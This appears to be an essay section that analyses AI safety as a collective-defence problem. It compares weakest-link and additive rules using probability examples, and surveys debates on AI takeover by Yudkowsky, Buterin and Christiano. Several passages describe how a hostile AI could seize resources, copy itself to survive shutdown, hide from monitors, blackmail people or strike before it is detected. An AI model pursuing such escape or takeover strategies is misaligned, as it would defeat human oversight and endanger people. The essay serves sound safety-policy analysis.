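An attacker's freedom to choose targets creates a weakest-link problem only if the harm spreads beyond the victim. *Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) adds a "weakest-target" game to the usual three rules. In this game, the attacker breaks into the least protected computers, perhaps to send spam from them, and leaves the rest alone. People tend to protect themselves too little under the weakest-link rule, but here they nearly always spend more than is best for the group, because each wants to be slightly better protected than the next person, which only moves the attack elsewhere.

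The table gives the most plausible answers to three of the questions for each part of the defence.

| Part of the defence | Can others make good a failure? | Can the attacker choose its target? | Does harm grow with the failing member's share? | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint in building and releasing systems | No | Yes | Only for lesser harms | Weakest-link, among developers able to build a dangerous system |
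| Security of model weights | No | Yes | No | Weakest-link |
| Alignment research | Yes | No | No | Best-shot for breakthroughs, sum for routine work |
| Adoption of that research | Rarely | Yes | Disputed | Weakest-link if one unsafe system is enough |
| Detection of a rogue system | Yes, if outsiders can see it | Yes | No | Best-shot for noticing, weakest-link for removing every copy |
| Protection of infrastructure | Yes, where there are backups | Yes | Partly | Between weakest-link and sum |
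| Open struggle over resources | Yes | Partly | Yes | Sum |

### Restraint and stolen models

If one developer releases a dangerous open-weight model, the others cannot undo the release, however careful they are. The weakest-link rule therefore fits this risk, but it applies only to developers able to build such a model. The harm from fraud or spam instead grows with the number of people using a careless developer's system, so a careless company with few users does little damage.

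Blomquist and colleagues would nevertheless extend basic monitoring to every country where anyone develops or deploys AI. One reason is what they call regulatory flight, in which developers move to countries with lighter rules. A country with no leading developer today could become the weakest link if strict rules elsewhere drove one there.

They also suggest that powerful states might act as a "privileged group", Olson's term for a group in which some members have enough at stake to supply a public good whatever others do. That could work for research, since the United States could pay for a discovery that everyone uses. But it works badly for restraint, because neither the United States nor China can make up for the other's lack of care.

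A thief who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Suppose ten developers have equally dangerous models. Nine each have a 5% chance of having their model stolen in a given year, and the tenth has a 50% chance. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen that year is 68%. Halving the risk at all nine safer developers lowers this to 60%, while cutting the tenth's risk to 5% lowers it to 40%. If the thief goes for the easiest target, the nine developers' improvements make no difference.

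*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends spreading technology that mainly helps defenders, and restricting technology that mainly helps attackers and could cause a catastrophe. On this view, access to a model that could design a pathogen should be restricted even if the model could also help find a cure, because a cure may take much longer to develop than a virus takes to spread.

### Finding a method and getting everyone to use it

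A reliable way of aligning AI systems would be a best-shot good if other developers could copy it. Much research is additive, with progress coming from many people testing systems and correcting small faults. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that some safety advances give little competitive advantage, so rivals can share them, as Boeing and Airbus share safety information.

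Other advances are harder to share. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which work that makes AI safer can also make it more powerful. They think developers can separate testing procedures, incident plans and shutdown mechanisms from capabilities fairly cleanly, but not alignment research or methods for supervising very capable systems. A leading country may therefore be least willing to share the discoveries that would be most valuable for others to copy.

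Even a freely available method does no good until developers use it. Suppose each of ten developers has a 10% chance of finding a reliable method, and a 90% chance of adopting one if anybody finds it. The chance that at least one finds it is 65%. If one does, the chance that all ten adopt it is 35%, so the chance of both is 23%. With twenty developers, the chance of discovery rises to 88%, but the chance that all of them adopt the method falls to 12%, and the chance of both is only 11%. If the ten additions are instead research teams that don't build AI systems, the chance of discovery still rises to 88%, but the chance of full adoption by developers stays at 35%, so the chance of both is 31%.

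*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that developing better tools does little by itself to get people to adopt them, and expects some incidents to persist that established practices could prevent. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a 2026 essay, makes the stronger claim that companies under competitive pressure neglect basic measures known from the start. It cites tentative estimates by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if only around ten people in each company are trying to implement safety measures, and at about 7% under a strong, enforced international agreement with a slowdown. The gap reflects more than adoption, because a slowdown would also give researchers more time to find better methods.

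Whether every developer has to adopt the shared method depends on what a single unsafe system could do, and on whether the method works. If it has a hidden flaw, every developer who adopts it gets the same flaw. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review comparing research on AI safety and AI ethics, warns that systems with common components can fail in the same way. It found only six papers that connected the two fields when discussing the collective safety of many AI systems.

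### Noticing a rogue system and removing it

If a rogue system leaves traces that outsiders can see, one alert observer can warn everybody. Suppose nine developers each have a 30% chance of noticing the system in a given month. If they watch independently, the chance that at least one notices is 96%. If they all use the same monitoring tool, and it either works for everyone or for no one, the chance is 30%. But if the system is hiding inside its own developer's computers, outside observers may see nothing, however many there are, so the quality of monitoring at the least vigilant developer matters.

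Removing a system is harder than noticing it. If it has copied itself to many computers, it survives if even one owner fails to shut down their copy, much as smallpox survived while any country was still infected.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers have planned mainly for prevention and too little for what happens when it fails. Preparing a response costs a company money while the benefits go to everyone, which encourages free-riding. Companies also prefer to keep their intentions vague so they have room to bargain with regulators and rivals.

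Mengesha proposes a registry in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would say in advance what they would do in specified emergencies. A public authority would check these plans for gaps and conflicts. Companies might also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised. The registry would mostly help with participants' low expectations of one another, the problem van Huyck's students had, because each participant could see what the others intended. It would do less about a company that doesn't care, unless the bond were large.

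### Power grids, hospitals and software

Attackers can choose among thousands of organisations, but a properly designed system doesn't collapse when one part fails. *The Weakest Link Fallacy*, an essay on computer security, gives the example of an aeroplane that loses an engine and keeps flying. A hospital with paper records and its own generator can keep treating patients after a cyberattack. Infrastructure therefore falls between the weakest-link and additive rules, and its owners can move it towards the additive rule by paying for backups.

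More capable AI could help either attackers or defenders. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) discusses an argument by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe about what happens as both sides put more into searching for software flaws. A program that doesn't change has a finite number of flaws, and an attacker can use only those the defender hasn't repaired. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender search for them independently and with equal skill.

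| Share of flaws each side can find | Flaws left to the attacker if the defender searches and repairs | Flaws left to the attacker if the defender does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 |
| 90% | 9 | 90 |
| 99% | 1 | 99 |

Better searching for flaws favours the attacker at first. It later favours the defender, but only if the defender actually finds and fixes the flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* stresses this condition, which matters most for organisations that are slow to adopt new technology. Even an average of one remaining flaw is too many if a single flaw is enough to shut down something vital.

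It is unclear whether AI will favour attackers or defenders. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects nine arguments that AI will favour defence and nine that it will favour offence, without trying to weigh them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that tools for finding flaws help attackers as well as defenders, and cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity.

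### The case that one hostile system is enough

Some people think all this protection would be useless against a sufficiently advanced system. Lawfare quotes the thesis of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They argue, roughly, that such a system would be so much better than people at inventing, planning and persuading that its initial share of the world's computers would hardly matter, because it could acquire the rest.

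Part of this view is about shared causes, although it looks like the strictest possible weakest-link claim. If present techniques always produce hostile superintelligence, there will be no friendly superintelligences to resist the first hostile one. We therefore can't infer from this view how a fight between one hostile system and nine aligned ones would go.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* does consider that fight. It proposes a "single domain theorem", which states that the whole defence fails if the attacker can win in any one domain that is sufficient for takeover. This is true almost by definition, so the dispute is over whether any domain is sufficient. The essay gives attackers a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in cyberspace, but calls these estimates speculative. It also notes that a defensive AI would have to obey the law, while a hostile one could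 steal money, break into servers and blackmail people. But a defensive AI could openly call on the police, public funds and other companies.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, disputes that an AI could easily take over in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He was answering a scenario in which the leading AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. His main complaint is that the attacker's technology advances rapidly in the scenario while everyone else's stands still. If the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories, he argues, the second strongest can put air filters and virus sensors in people's buildings.

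Buterin guesses that cleaner air could cut the spread of a disease by a factor of 4, immediate warning of infection by 3, and stronger immunity by 1.5, which multiply to a factor of 18. A disease as contagious as measles, with each case infecting about 15 people who aren't immune, would then infect fewer than one and die out. Without cleaner air, the factor would be 4.5, and each case would infect more than three others. His defence thus relies on very wide adoption. He says it also requires that the hostile AI doesn't already control local security forces, can't disable everyone's computers at once, and can't talk people out of defending themselves.

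Even a partly successful defence might deter an AI that already has a lot to lose. But Buterin accepts that defence is unrealistic if one developer gets far ahead of the rest, and concludes that powerful AI should be spread among many. Someone who thinks the weakest-link rule applies would want fewer developers, since each additional one might fail.

Much therefore depends on how quickly AI passes the human level. In the discussion of *The Problem*, an essay on the danger of superintelligence, one critic argued that several years of roughly human-level AI would leave the world much better prepared for a vastly superhuman system. If AI went from one to the other in a few weeks, the defenders might have no comparable system to use.

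### Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out the idea behind the more hopeful position in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. People then hold 99 parts, each as large as the AI's. If a group with one of those parts can always find a strategy that gains as much influence as the AI's would, the AI can expect no more influence than any such group, and people can expect to keep 99% of the influence over the long-run future. The idea rests on an argument by the researcher Jessica Taylor about games in which the players divide a fixed total.

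The name comes from games such as noughts and crosses, where an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy himself. Christiano's assumption requires only that an equally good strategy be available, not that anyone copy the AI's actual moves. The influence that strategy secures is "flexible", meaning that people can decide later how to use it.

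This is close to the sum rule, because influence is proportional to total resources and one member's failure removes only that member's share. It differs from a lottery contest, even though the expected share is the same. Losing 1% of the future is a small loss, but a 1% chance of losing everything may mean a 1% chance of extinction.

The argument assumes that people have aligned AI to do their thinking, because without it they couldn't match an unaligned AI's strategies. Christiano lists ten other ways the argument could fail. A particularly serious one is that people are fragile. An AI that doesn't need breathable air can threaten to poison it, and people can't make an equivalent threat. The fixed total also matters here, because if one side can destroy most of what both are competing for, the other side gains little from being able to do the same.

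Surprise also makes the contest asymmetric. A hostile AI with 1% of the resources knows that it has an opponent, while the people with the other 99% may not. If it can eliminate them before they find out, their larger share won't help them.

Wei Dai, a longstanding critic of Christiano's approach, raised a different problem in the comments. A corrigible AI, one that accepts correction and respects its user's wishes, will also follow wishes that are mistaken. It may then lose to an AI that simply pursues its goal, and its user may not understand the best strategy well enough to choose it. Christiano replied that the user would ask for influence to use later and for help in staying in control, and the AI would work out how to get them. He didn't have in mind instructions such as "start a car company".

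That answer works if people are willing to delegate the strategy. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, doubts that they would trust even a well-behaved AI enough to do so. He expects good systems to fail in many scenarios, both for this reason and because attack is easier than defence. Christiano himself worries that people will hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. Wei Dai suggested that Christiano's "assumption" is better understood as a goal that people could work to achieve.

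### Ten developers and one hostile system

Suppose ten developers have equal resources, and one developer's AI system turns hostile and seizes all of its developer's resources. The other nine have aligned systems and fight back. In a lottery contest under the sum rule, the defence wins with probability 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. Under a strict weakest-link rule, the defence has no chance, because the safety of all ten equals the restraint of the one that failed, which is zero.

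The chance of winning is 90% only if all nine defenders commit everything they have. The ninth to join raises it only from 88.9% to 90%, so defenders are still tempted to free-ride. If each defender values winning at four times one developer's entire resources, the nine together will commit only as much as one developer has, and their chance falls to 50%. For all nine to commit everything, each would have to value winning at no less than 100 times those resources.

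The next table shows how the result changes if offence has an advantage or if defenders notice the attack only after a delay. In the rows on delay, the hostile system doubles its resources each month by breaking into the other developers' computers.

| Situation | Defence's chance under the sum rule |
|---|---|
| Defenders notice when the system controls a tenth of its own developer's resources | 99% |
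| Defenders notice when it controls all of them | 90% |
| They notice one month later | 80% |
| Two months later | 60% |
| Three months later | 20% |
| No delay, but each unit of attack counts as much as 3 units of defence | 75% |
| No delay, but it counts as much as 9 units | 50% |
| No delay, but it counts as much as 81 units | 10% |

Three months of inattention harm the defence about as much as a thirty-six-fold advantage to offence. If the stronger side always won, the defence would win until each unit of attack counted as much as nine units of defence, and lose beyond that. A 90% chance of winning is reassuring only if such attacks are rare, because a defence facing ten separate attacks at those odds would win all ten 35% of the time.

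A capability threshold works differently, because a hostile system below it can't cause a catastrophe. Suppose each of the ten systems has a 10% chance of turning hostile, and a catastrophe happens once enough of them do.

| Hostile systems needed for a catastrophe | Chance if failures are independent | Chance if half the risk comes from a cause common to all ten | Chance if all ten always fail together |
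|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 45% | 10% |
| 2 | 26% | 14% | 10% |
| 3 | 7% | 6% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 5% | 10% |

Whether developers should all use the best alignment method or deliberately use different ones depends on how much damage a single system could do. If one hostile system is enough to cause a catastrophe, the weakest-link rule applies, and ten different designs are more dangerous than ten copies of the same one. If it takes five hostile systems, different designs give strong protection, and the main danger is a flaw that all the systems share.
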